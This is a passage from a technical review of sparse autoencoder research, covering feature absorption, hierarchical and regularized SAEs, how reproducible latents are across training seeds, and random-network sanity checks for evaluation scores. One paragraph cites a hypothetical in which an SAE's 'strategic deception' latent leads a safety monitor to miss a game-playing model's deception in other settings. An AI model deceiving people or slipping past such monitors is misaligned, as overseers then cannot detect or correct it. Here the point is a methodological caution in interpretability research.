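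In Cao and colleagues' tree SAE, a child latent can't be active unless its parent is, so the fully absorbed code is impossible for any pair in the tree. A parent active at a strength of only 0.01 would satisfy this rule, but the upper levels of the tree must also reconstruct the activation alone, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. On GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found that the tree SAE had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs at roughly 24,000 latents, and less at 6,000. The rigid tree also left more latents permanently inactive, and some of its parent-child pairs still had unrelated meanings.

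Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty for similar latents, which they call cross-sample consistency regularization, or C²R. For each latent, training finds the latent with the most similar direction and adds

(cos θ)² × (‖f₁‖ + ‖f₂‖)

where θ is the angle between the two directions and ‖f₁‖ is the square root of the sum of the first latent's squared strengths over a batch. The penalty is zero if the directions are at 90 degrees or more.

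In this example, penalizing similar directions is mostly what prevents absorption. For ten inputs in the example's proportions, separate latents have no penalty because their directions are perpendicular. Absorbed latents have (cos θ)² = 0.5 and norms of √2 each, for a penalty of 1.41. The norms alone would not prevent absorption, because their sum is lowest, at 2.61, for partial absorption with δ = 0.41. The sum is 2.73 for separate latents and 2.83 for full absorption.

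The table gives absorption rates from Jin and colleagues for SAEs with about 100 active latents per token. The baseline is Batch TopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch. OrtSAE is an earlier method that also penalizes similar directions. The reconstruction score measures how close the model's output probabilities stay to the originals when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. A score of 1 means no change.

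| | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Reconstruction, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.962 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.960 |

The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption on Gemma and Llama, although Jin and colleagues say C²R had the lowest rate on both 8-billion-parameter models. They prefer C²R because it doesn't reduce reconstruction quality, but the difference in quality between the two methods is small, and their reconstruction scores were the same at a later layer of Gemma. More data didn't solve the problem. A Batch TopK SAE trained on twice as much text still had an absorption rate of 21.5%.

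The low rates for Qwen are harder to explain. The model may represent spelling differently, or the layer tested may be a poor place to look for it. Either way, we can't assume that one absorption rate applies to SAEs in general.

### A different event with the same name

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for the collapse of several child concepts into one shared direction, as when "apple", "banana" and "pear" become a single "fruit" latent. Here the children disappear and the parent remains, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' example the "short" latent is active and the parent is not.

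Their model gives each child the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is shared by the whole family and each rᵢ is perpendicular to everything else. If *k* children are active at once, representing each of them costs λ*k*, where λ is the price of one active latent. Using only v costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²*k*. The shared direction is cheaper when

λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

With three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. This kind of collapse doesn't occur with only one active child, because using the child's own latent always gives a lower loss. The "short" example, however, requires only one active child.

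The difference matters when comparing remedies. Zhang and colleagues predict that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to α², or 0.25 in this example, so the shared direction alone would be chosen more often. A Matryoshka SAE could therefore have less absorption by Chanin and colleagues' definition but more by Zhang and colleagues'.

### Does a remedy recover the network's hierarchy or impose one?

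Suppose one network writes w₁ for every dog and adds w₂ for Labradors. Another network has no general direction for dogs, but writes w₁ for other breeds and w₁ + w₂ for Labradors, and its later layers treat these as two unrelated signals. Both networks produce the same activations, shown in the first table. Separate latents correctly describe the first network, and the absorbed latents correctly describe the second. A method that always keeps the parent latent active would give the second network a "dog" feature that it doesn't use.

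There is some evidence that the model itself has the parent feature for first letters. The ablations on "short" showed that the model used the S direction on that word even though the S latent did not activate. The absorption rate also compares latents with probes trained without the SAE, so a lower rate means the latents agree better with something found independently of the SAE. Matryoshka latents also scored higher than Batch TopK latents (0.117 against 0.035) in a test that ablated latents to remove an unwanted association from a classifier, which suggests that the remedies for absorption improve more than one spelling score.

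But the spelling test covers 26 categories that researchers chose in advance. In a tree learned from ordinary text, most of the proposed parents haven't been tested this way. Cao and colleagues evaluated their parent-child pairs with linear probes and by reading examples, but neither method shows that later layers use the parent on the child's inputs. A better test would be to remove the parent's direction from those inputs and check whether the general behaviour disappears, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

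The researcher also decides much of the hierarchy's shape before training. The four levels of Cao and colleagues' tree had 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 latents, sizes they based on the width of GPT-2's residual stream. During training, the method assigns more children to parents with a larger accumulated reconstruction loss, to keep latents from going unused. The number of children under "dog" therefore needn't match the number of kinds of dog the network distinguishes.

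When Jin and colleagues raised the strength of the penalty in C²R from 0.1 to 10, absorption fell from 19.3% to 4.3%. They chose 5, the largest value they tried that didn't harm reconstruction. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it doesn't establish how much two directions overlap in the network. They acknowledge that the penalty may suppress real structure when distinct features have moderately similar directions.

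A method that succeeds on artificial data may still produce absorption in a real language model. Matching pursuit SAEs, the method proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, learned a known hierarchy in a toy dataset. On GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found that these SAEs had the best reconstruction of those tested but more absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. Even when a hierarchical loss works as intended, it doesn't determine which latents will fill the hierarchy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

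## Do repeated training runs find the same features?

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations, can still end up with different latents if they start from different seeds.

### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run doesn't correspond to latent 500 in another. To pair them up, researchers usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity and count a pair as a match at 0.7 or above, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above what chance would produce. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and even the closest of 16,384 random directions would almost never reach a similarity of 0.2 with a given latent.

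Nearest matching pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner and maximizes the total similarity. Suppose one dictionary has directions at 0 and 20 degrees in a plane, and another has them at 10 and 90 degrees. Nearest matching pairs both latents in the first dictionary with the 10-degree direction, each at a similarity of 0.98. One-to-one matching pairs the 0-degree direction with the 10-degree one, but the 20-degree direction with the 90-degree one, at a similarity of 0.34, so only the first pair counts as a match.

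Two latents with similar directions don't necessarily do the same thing. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. They propose a way of matching latents that can divide one latent's activity among several in another run, which shows differences that a yes-or-no match can hide. In one comparison, their method matched 99% of the activity of a latent for words like "mom" and "dad" to a single latent in another run, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's activity.

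*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares the effects of latents rather than their directions. Li ablated a latent in a vision model, separately ablated its one-to-one match from another training run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In three settings with different combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the 12% setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7.

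### Two runs with 30% in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents between SAEs one-to-one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

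The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs for the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero.

A latent can be easy to interpret even if another training run doesn't find it. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was matched with in the other run responded to short pieces of longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

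Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of strengths were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This fits the earlier finding by Leask and colleagues that 94% of latents in their small ReLU dictionaries had matches. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

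### Ninety-six runs

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) measures how often each latent reappears across training runs. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same activations in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active on each token. The researchers then took one SAE as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents, using nearest matching on decoder directions with a threshold of 0.7.

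On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.) The remaining 38% fall between these extremes and must reappear in roughly 60% of runs on average to produce the overall mean.

Unstable latents tended to respond to the surface form of words, such as the opening letters "Tro". Stable ones more often responded to phrases and constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

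To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, the researchers removed sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction and put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still had only a small effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Rarity alone can't explain this difference, since four unstable latents have more total activity (0.72%) than one stable latent. But an average over ordinary text could miss a latent that matters a great deal in a few contexts.

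They also built a dictionary by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and training the result on about 2 million tokens. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, and a dictionary of the least reproducible latents did much worse. On standard benchmarks, the pooled dictionary's descriptions were slightly more accurate (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove information by ablating latents. During the brief training, some of its latents also moved toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

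Instability also depends on the type of SAE. The table shows results for the same layer and dictionary size.

| Type of SAE | Average number active | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

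The SAEs in the second and third rows explain nearly the same amount of variance, but the ReLU SAE has about a ninth as many unstable latents and uses almost three times as many latents per token. More training did not remove the instability in TopK SAEs, whose share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Why 30% and 75% can both be right

The average reappearance rate is also the share of latents that should match between two typical runs, so the two main figures measure similar things, though in very different settings.

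| | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP block | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP block | 32,000 | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction at least 0.7 | about 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average decoder similarity after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |

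The choice between nearest and one-to-one matching probably matters little, because Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same matches either way, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Requiring the encoders to agree as well can only lower the share of latents that count as matched. A larger dictionary can raise or lower the share of unstable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

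The last row comes from *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that dictionaries can be much more consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Its 0.80 is an average similarity, not a share of latents. If three quarters of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80, but a quarter of the latents would have no match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting an average similarity, the share above 0.7 and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count together.

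Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU ones, while the other two studies found the opposite. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which are less likely to recur across runs. In their TopK SAEs, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of latents to 0.96 for the most common. They chose each SAE's settings to maximize consistency, so which type is more consistent seems to depend on how researchers tune it.

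### One plane, many sets of directions

Two training runs can find different features without either missing anything. Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a position on a circle. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover the circle's plane. Directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are enough, and so are directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, because in either set every point on the circle is a sum of two neighbouring directions with nonnegative strengths.

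For a point on a circle of radius 1, at an angle φ past the nearest direction before it, the two strengths are

cos φ + sin φ/√3 and 2 sin φ/√3

and their sum is 2 cos(φ − 60°). This is 1 if the point lies along one of the directions and 2 if it lies halfway between them. A single day can therefore cost more in one dictionary than in the other. But if points cover the circle evenly, the average cost is about 1.65 for every rotation, and for seven evenly spaced days it stays between 1.64 and 1.66. The penalty gives training almost no reason to choose one rotation over another, so the seed can decide.

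In the example, each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two dictionaries have no latents in common by the usual rule. But they span exactly the same plane, so the plane is reproducible even though the individual directions are not.

Yao and colleagues describe the general version of this freedom. Replacing the latents with mixtures of one another and adjusting their strengths to compensate leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With a penalty on individual strengths, the only remaining freedom is to reorder the latents and flip their signs. The circle is a special case because rotation changes the penalty at individual points but hardly changes its average.

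A single circle can't explain all the instability, however. If each run's SAE spreads four or more latents evenly around the circle, every latent from one run is within 45 degrees of a latent from another, however the two sets are rotated. Their similarity is then at least 0.707, which counts as a match. With seven latents, the SAE could point one at each day, which would lower the average penalty to 1 and fix the rotation. Similarities as low as 0.10 require subspaces with more than two dimensions. In 16 dimensions, for example, a direction with equal components along 16 perpendicular axes has a similarity of only 0.25 with each.

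Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. This shows that shared subspaces can cause instability. But if each SAE had many latents in the plane, rotation within it would not produce such a low rate, so the SAEs presumably also mixed in directions from outside the plane.

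In the GPT-2 SAEs, the unstable latents had an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents. (Effective rank counts dimensions, giving less weight to those the latents' directions barely use.) The main subspace for unstable latents in one run also accounted for those in other runs almost as well as for its own. However, 450 dimensions is a broad region, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 59% of a typical direction's squared length. These results don't identify a small plane, or the concept it represents, for each unstable latent.

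### Curved concepts in language models

Research on concept manifolds gives better evidence that small subspaces can be meaningful units. A manifold here is a curve or surface along which a concept varies, such as a ring for the days of the week. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes for days, ages, temperatures and colours at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

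An SAE could capture a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that spans its subspace, or it could tile the manifold, with different latents covering different parts. Bhalla and colleagues compared five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The SAEs needed many more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, and many of those latents overlapped. On a manifold representing calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

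They suggest that different runs may find different but equally valid tilings. This is an interpretation of earlier results on instability, since their own experiments compared architectures, sizes and sparsity levels, not seeds. They also found that similarity between decoder directions was a poor way to tell which latents belonged to the same manifold, and that whether latents tended to be active together was a better guide. Matching dictionaries by direction alone could therefore miss a manifold's group of latents even if the group recurred across runs.

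In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) treat a group of directions as a single unit. On GPT-2, their SASA method used 4,096 groups of six directions and kept the 20 most active groups for each token. Within an active group, all six coordinates can vary without a further sparsity penalty.

This removes an incentive to split a concept. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the usual penalty on the sum of strengths can favor extra directions inside a plane that the existing ones already cover, as it did with the "blue square" diagonal. They also prove that, in an idealized case with one multidimensional feature, SASA's best solution uses a single group that spans the feature's subspace. The theorem determines the subspace and how the group reconstructs it, but not the individual coordinates inside the group. It doesn't cover inputs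 that contain several features at once.

In Mistral-7B, one group contained the full ring of months in calendar order. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the activation's component in the subspace of a group selected for months reduced the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. On GPT-2, the group that best detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, could also be used to identify which member was present with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE with the same number of directions. Absorption across these families fell from 46% to 24%. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and the groups were harder to describe in words.

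The GPT-2 scores are averages over three seeds, so they are reproducible, but this doesn't show that each run finds the same groups. The researcher also chooses the size of the groups, and reducing it from six directions to two raised family absorption from 24% to 43%. A subspace-aware method therefore moves the choice from individual directions to the size of the subspace.

### Artefacts, subspaces or a sample?

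There are two reasons to treat unstable latents as artefacts: they have little effect, and changing the type of SAE can make nearly all of them disappear. *Aligned Training* (2026) also found that results depend on the method in Gemma 2 2B, where a change to the training method made the directions more similar across seeds. A latent that exists only with one seed and one training setup is hard to call part of the network.

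The subspace explanation fits the circle, the artificial data and the overlap between runs. But the unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to fragments of words, whereas the best examples of manifolds are days, months and colours. No one has yet shown that the word fragments lie on similar shapes, or that the unstable latents in real dictionaries are rotations of one another within small subspaces.

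A third possibility is that a dictionary is too small to hold every rare feature, so each run learns a different selection. Song and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data that had far more features than the dictionary had latents. This would explain why latents that appear in only one run can have precise descriptions, such as the one for Supreme Court citations. Larger dictionaries should then also be more stable, which was true at layer 4 of GPT-2 but not at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

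Li tried replacing a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents from another run. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs, and the combination reproduced the effect of the ablation for at most 11 of them. This rules out the possibility that one latent was simply split into several. It doesn't rule out a rotation, because rotated latents switch on for different inputs, which fixed weights can't correct.

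The explanations can each be true of different latents. In the stable half of the GPT-2 dictionary, individual directions are reproducible enough to study. For some of the other latents, a subspace is the better candidate, but the evidence for this is good only where researchers have found the shape and shown that moving along it changes the model's predictions.

### A method can repeat its own bias

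Even if every run found the same unit, that would not prove that the network uses it. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives essentially the same answer every time, but a network needn't compute with those directions. SAEs also have reproducible biases. If the loss favours a "blue square" latent, or a "starts with S" latent that leaves out "short", many runs may learn it for that reason alone.

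Training runs can also agree because they share a starting point. Archetypal SAEs build their latents from representative data points, and earlier work reported that this made them much more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that both runs in that comparison started from the same cluster centres, so the test couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the shared start. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar problem with Gemma Scope. Its makers told them that every SAE in the collection used the same seed, which may explain why another group could match latents between neighbouring layers.

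Something about the trained network, and not only the method's bias, makes many latents recur across runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. But a latent could recur because its direction is common in the activations, even if no later layer treats that direction separately.

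## Do good scores show that features belong to the network?

An SAE learns from activations, which reflect both the text a network reads and what the network does with it. An SAE can therefore pick up a pattern in the text that plays no part in the network's computation. Stefan Heimersheim describes this worry in a comment on LessWrong, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* He imagines a language model that never saw Wikipedia in training, and an SAE fitted to its activations on text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to have a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, even though the model had no reason to reserve a direction for it.

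In another of Heimersheim's imagined cases, an SAE fitted to a model playing Civilization and Risk has a latent for "strategic deception". The model has no such feature. Its deception comes from a broader "power dynamics" feature, and the examples of deception in these two games happen to have similar activations. A safety monitor that relied on the latent would miss deception from the same source in other settings.

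Researchers usually cite test scores as evidence for the latents they find. Those scores would help show that the latents belong to the network if SAEs scored much worse on networks that had learned nothing, or when parts of the SAE were random.

### What the usual scores measure

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

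Here x̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that the dictionary preserves most of what is in the activations, but not that its directions are the right ones, since a dictionary with six latents for colours and shapes and one with nine latents for their combinations both score 1.

In automated interpretability, one language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. A high score means that the latent follows a pattern people can put into words, but the pattern may be a property of the text rather than of the network.

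Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents are enough to classify text by language, profession or some other property. Researchers pick the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a simple classifier on it. Good accuracy shows that the information is easy to extract. But with tens of thousands of latents, one may match the property by chance, and the test doesn't check whether later layers use the same information.

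Causal editing comes closest to testing what the network uses. In the RAVEL benchmark, researchers replace some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and put the result back into the model. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. A training procedure selects which latents to swap, so success shows that some set of latents separates country from language, but not that each latent is a unit.

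The scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. Two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for automated interpretability, and at least 0.035 for probing with one latent, to be reliably different. Two other common tests sometimes gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. One of them was the kind of unwanted-association test on which Matryoshka SAEs had beaten Batch TopK.

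Chanin also checked some of the tests on artificial data with known features. This check isn't possible for automated interpretability, which needs real text, or for RAVEL, which needs a real model to edit.

### SAEs fitted to networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to three kinds of random versions of the same models. The first kind replaced the numbers in every weight matrix with random ones that had the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. The third was the models before training.

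As a further control, they gave the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different input each time. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active on each token. For 100 latents from each SAE, a judge model classified whether the tokens marked in a passage fitted the latent's description. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

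In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Earlier comparisons also distinguished trained networks from random ones, including one by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers and another on models that play chess. The scores therefore don't overlap in every model, but they do in the models most like those people want to interpret.

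One possible reason is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector. In a random version of the largest model, for example, one latent at layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and others responded to "papers" or "tasks". Multiplying by random weights also doesn't destroy sparse structure. If an activation is a sparse sum Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds their strengths, then multiplying it by a matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the strengths the same. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

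The group did find a difference between trained and random networks when it measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, while in random ones it was usually lower and did not grow in the same way. Only trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, such as one at layer 16 for numbers in street addresses, which scored 0.96.

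Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't by themselves show that an SAE has found learned computation. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. They add that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since the network really does pass on which word it received. On that view, the "Stark" latent is a property of the network, but not one that it learned.

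*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, turns this kind of control into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to many randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 19 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. The result depends on the score used. For the largest Pythia model, average interpretability would probably fail this test, but the spread over tokens would probably pass.

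### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network intact and made parts of the SAE random. Before that, they tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, which matched the data.

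When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Batch TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. Batch TopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, with a similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common.

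These percentages give equal weight to a feature seen once in 300,000 inputs and one seen once in 16. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE could therefore miss most of the features and still describe much of what happens on a typical input. This doesn't help anyone who wants a complete catalogue, and it doesn't apply to the failures when all features were equally common. The features were also independent of one another, unlike those in language, but the ranking was similar on a separate artificial benchmark with hierarchies and correlations, where TopK again did best.

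For the test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active, and how strongly.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training can adjust only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
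- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move until its similarity to its starting point falls to 0.8. The encoder is free to learn.

The table shows results for Batch TopK SAEs with about 160 active latents.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
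| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. The paper's summary lists control scores of 0.87 for automated interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE. But the interpretability and editing scores come from the control with a soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score comes from the one with a frozen decoder.

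The 0.03 gap in probing is within the noise that Chanin measured for single runs, but the equally small gap in interpretability is larger than the noise. Across all the models, layers and controls that Korznikov and colleagues compared, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each average came from only three training runs.

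Editing scores are easy to misread because doing nothing earns about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. At that layer, the editing score hardly differed between a working SAE and a broken one. In the table, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only about 0.05 above the score for doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is about 0.22 above it.

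### How random is a soft-frozen SAE?

The soft-frozen decoder is the weakest of the three controls because so much of it is learned. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction, a latent can end up at

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose v freely. Because random directions are nearly perpendicular in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a component of 0.6 along a useful direction is a lot. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out latents that point almost straight at the feature, but not latents with a large component along it.

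The encoder is also unrestricted, and it determines when a latent is active. Automated interpretability measures this activity, so a score of 0.87 is not surprising. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

When the group tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a learned component of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score to 0.64. Explained variance fell by more, to 0.69. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE also reached most of its final explained variance after 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to where they started. To explain these results, the group hypothesizes that an SAE can score well by learning to choose from a large set of nearly random directions.

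If trained SAEs stay close to their random starting directions, retraining them from different seeds should reveal it. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs have latents that start at different random directions, r₁ and r₂, and both learn the same direction v. The resulting latents are 0.8r₁ + 0.6v and 0.8r₂ + 0.6v, with a similarity of about 0.36, far below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. But about half of the latents in GPT-2's TopK dictionaries matched in nearly every run, and those stable latents carried most of the signal. Their directions can't have stayed that close to their random starting points.

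Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE run all three controls and look at the gap on each score separately.

### An average can hide the latents that matter most

Most evaluations give every latent the same weight, even though some are far more active than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of an input's total activation, averaged over inputs. They tested more than 600 SAEs of seven types.

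Their interpretability test is also stricter than the usual one. A judge model reads a latent's description and three passages on which the latent has low, medium and high activation, then must rank the passages by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. In a check on 80 artificial latents, they created a false description for each by swapping the high and medium activations. The true description scored higher than the false one for all 80 latents on the new test, but for at most 22 when scores were based only on whether a latent is active.

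The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest scored 64.1%. The overall gap is small, but it was about 6 points for Batch TopK SAEs and 5 for TopK SAEs, and it remained after the researchers matched latents for how often they were active. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. All these scores rely on a language model's judgement, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the percentages.

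Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates. In the median SAE, a latent in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many close matches in the same dictionary as the average active latent. In Zhang and Wang's example from Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the probability of the same word by a similar amount.

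The model's response suggests that these two latents are largely one direction, which the SAE has split by context. Each latent could still have a good description of its own, and the pair would then count as two successes in an interpretability score.

### Does this mean that SAEs find nothing?

The experiments with random controls remove a reason to believe that a trained SAE's latents reflect something the network learned, but none of them shows that the latents are artefacts. If a test gives nearly the same result in both cases, passing it is only weak evidence for either.

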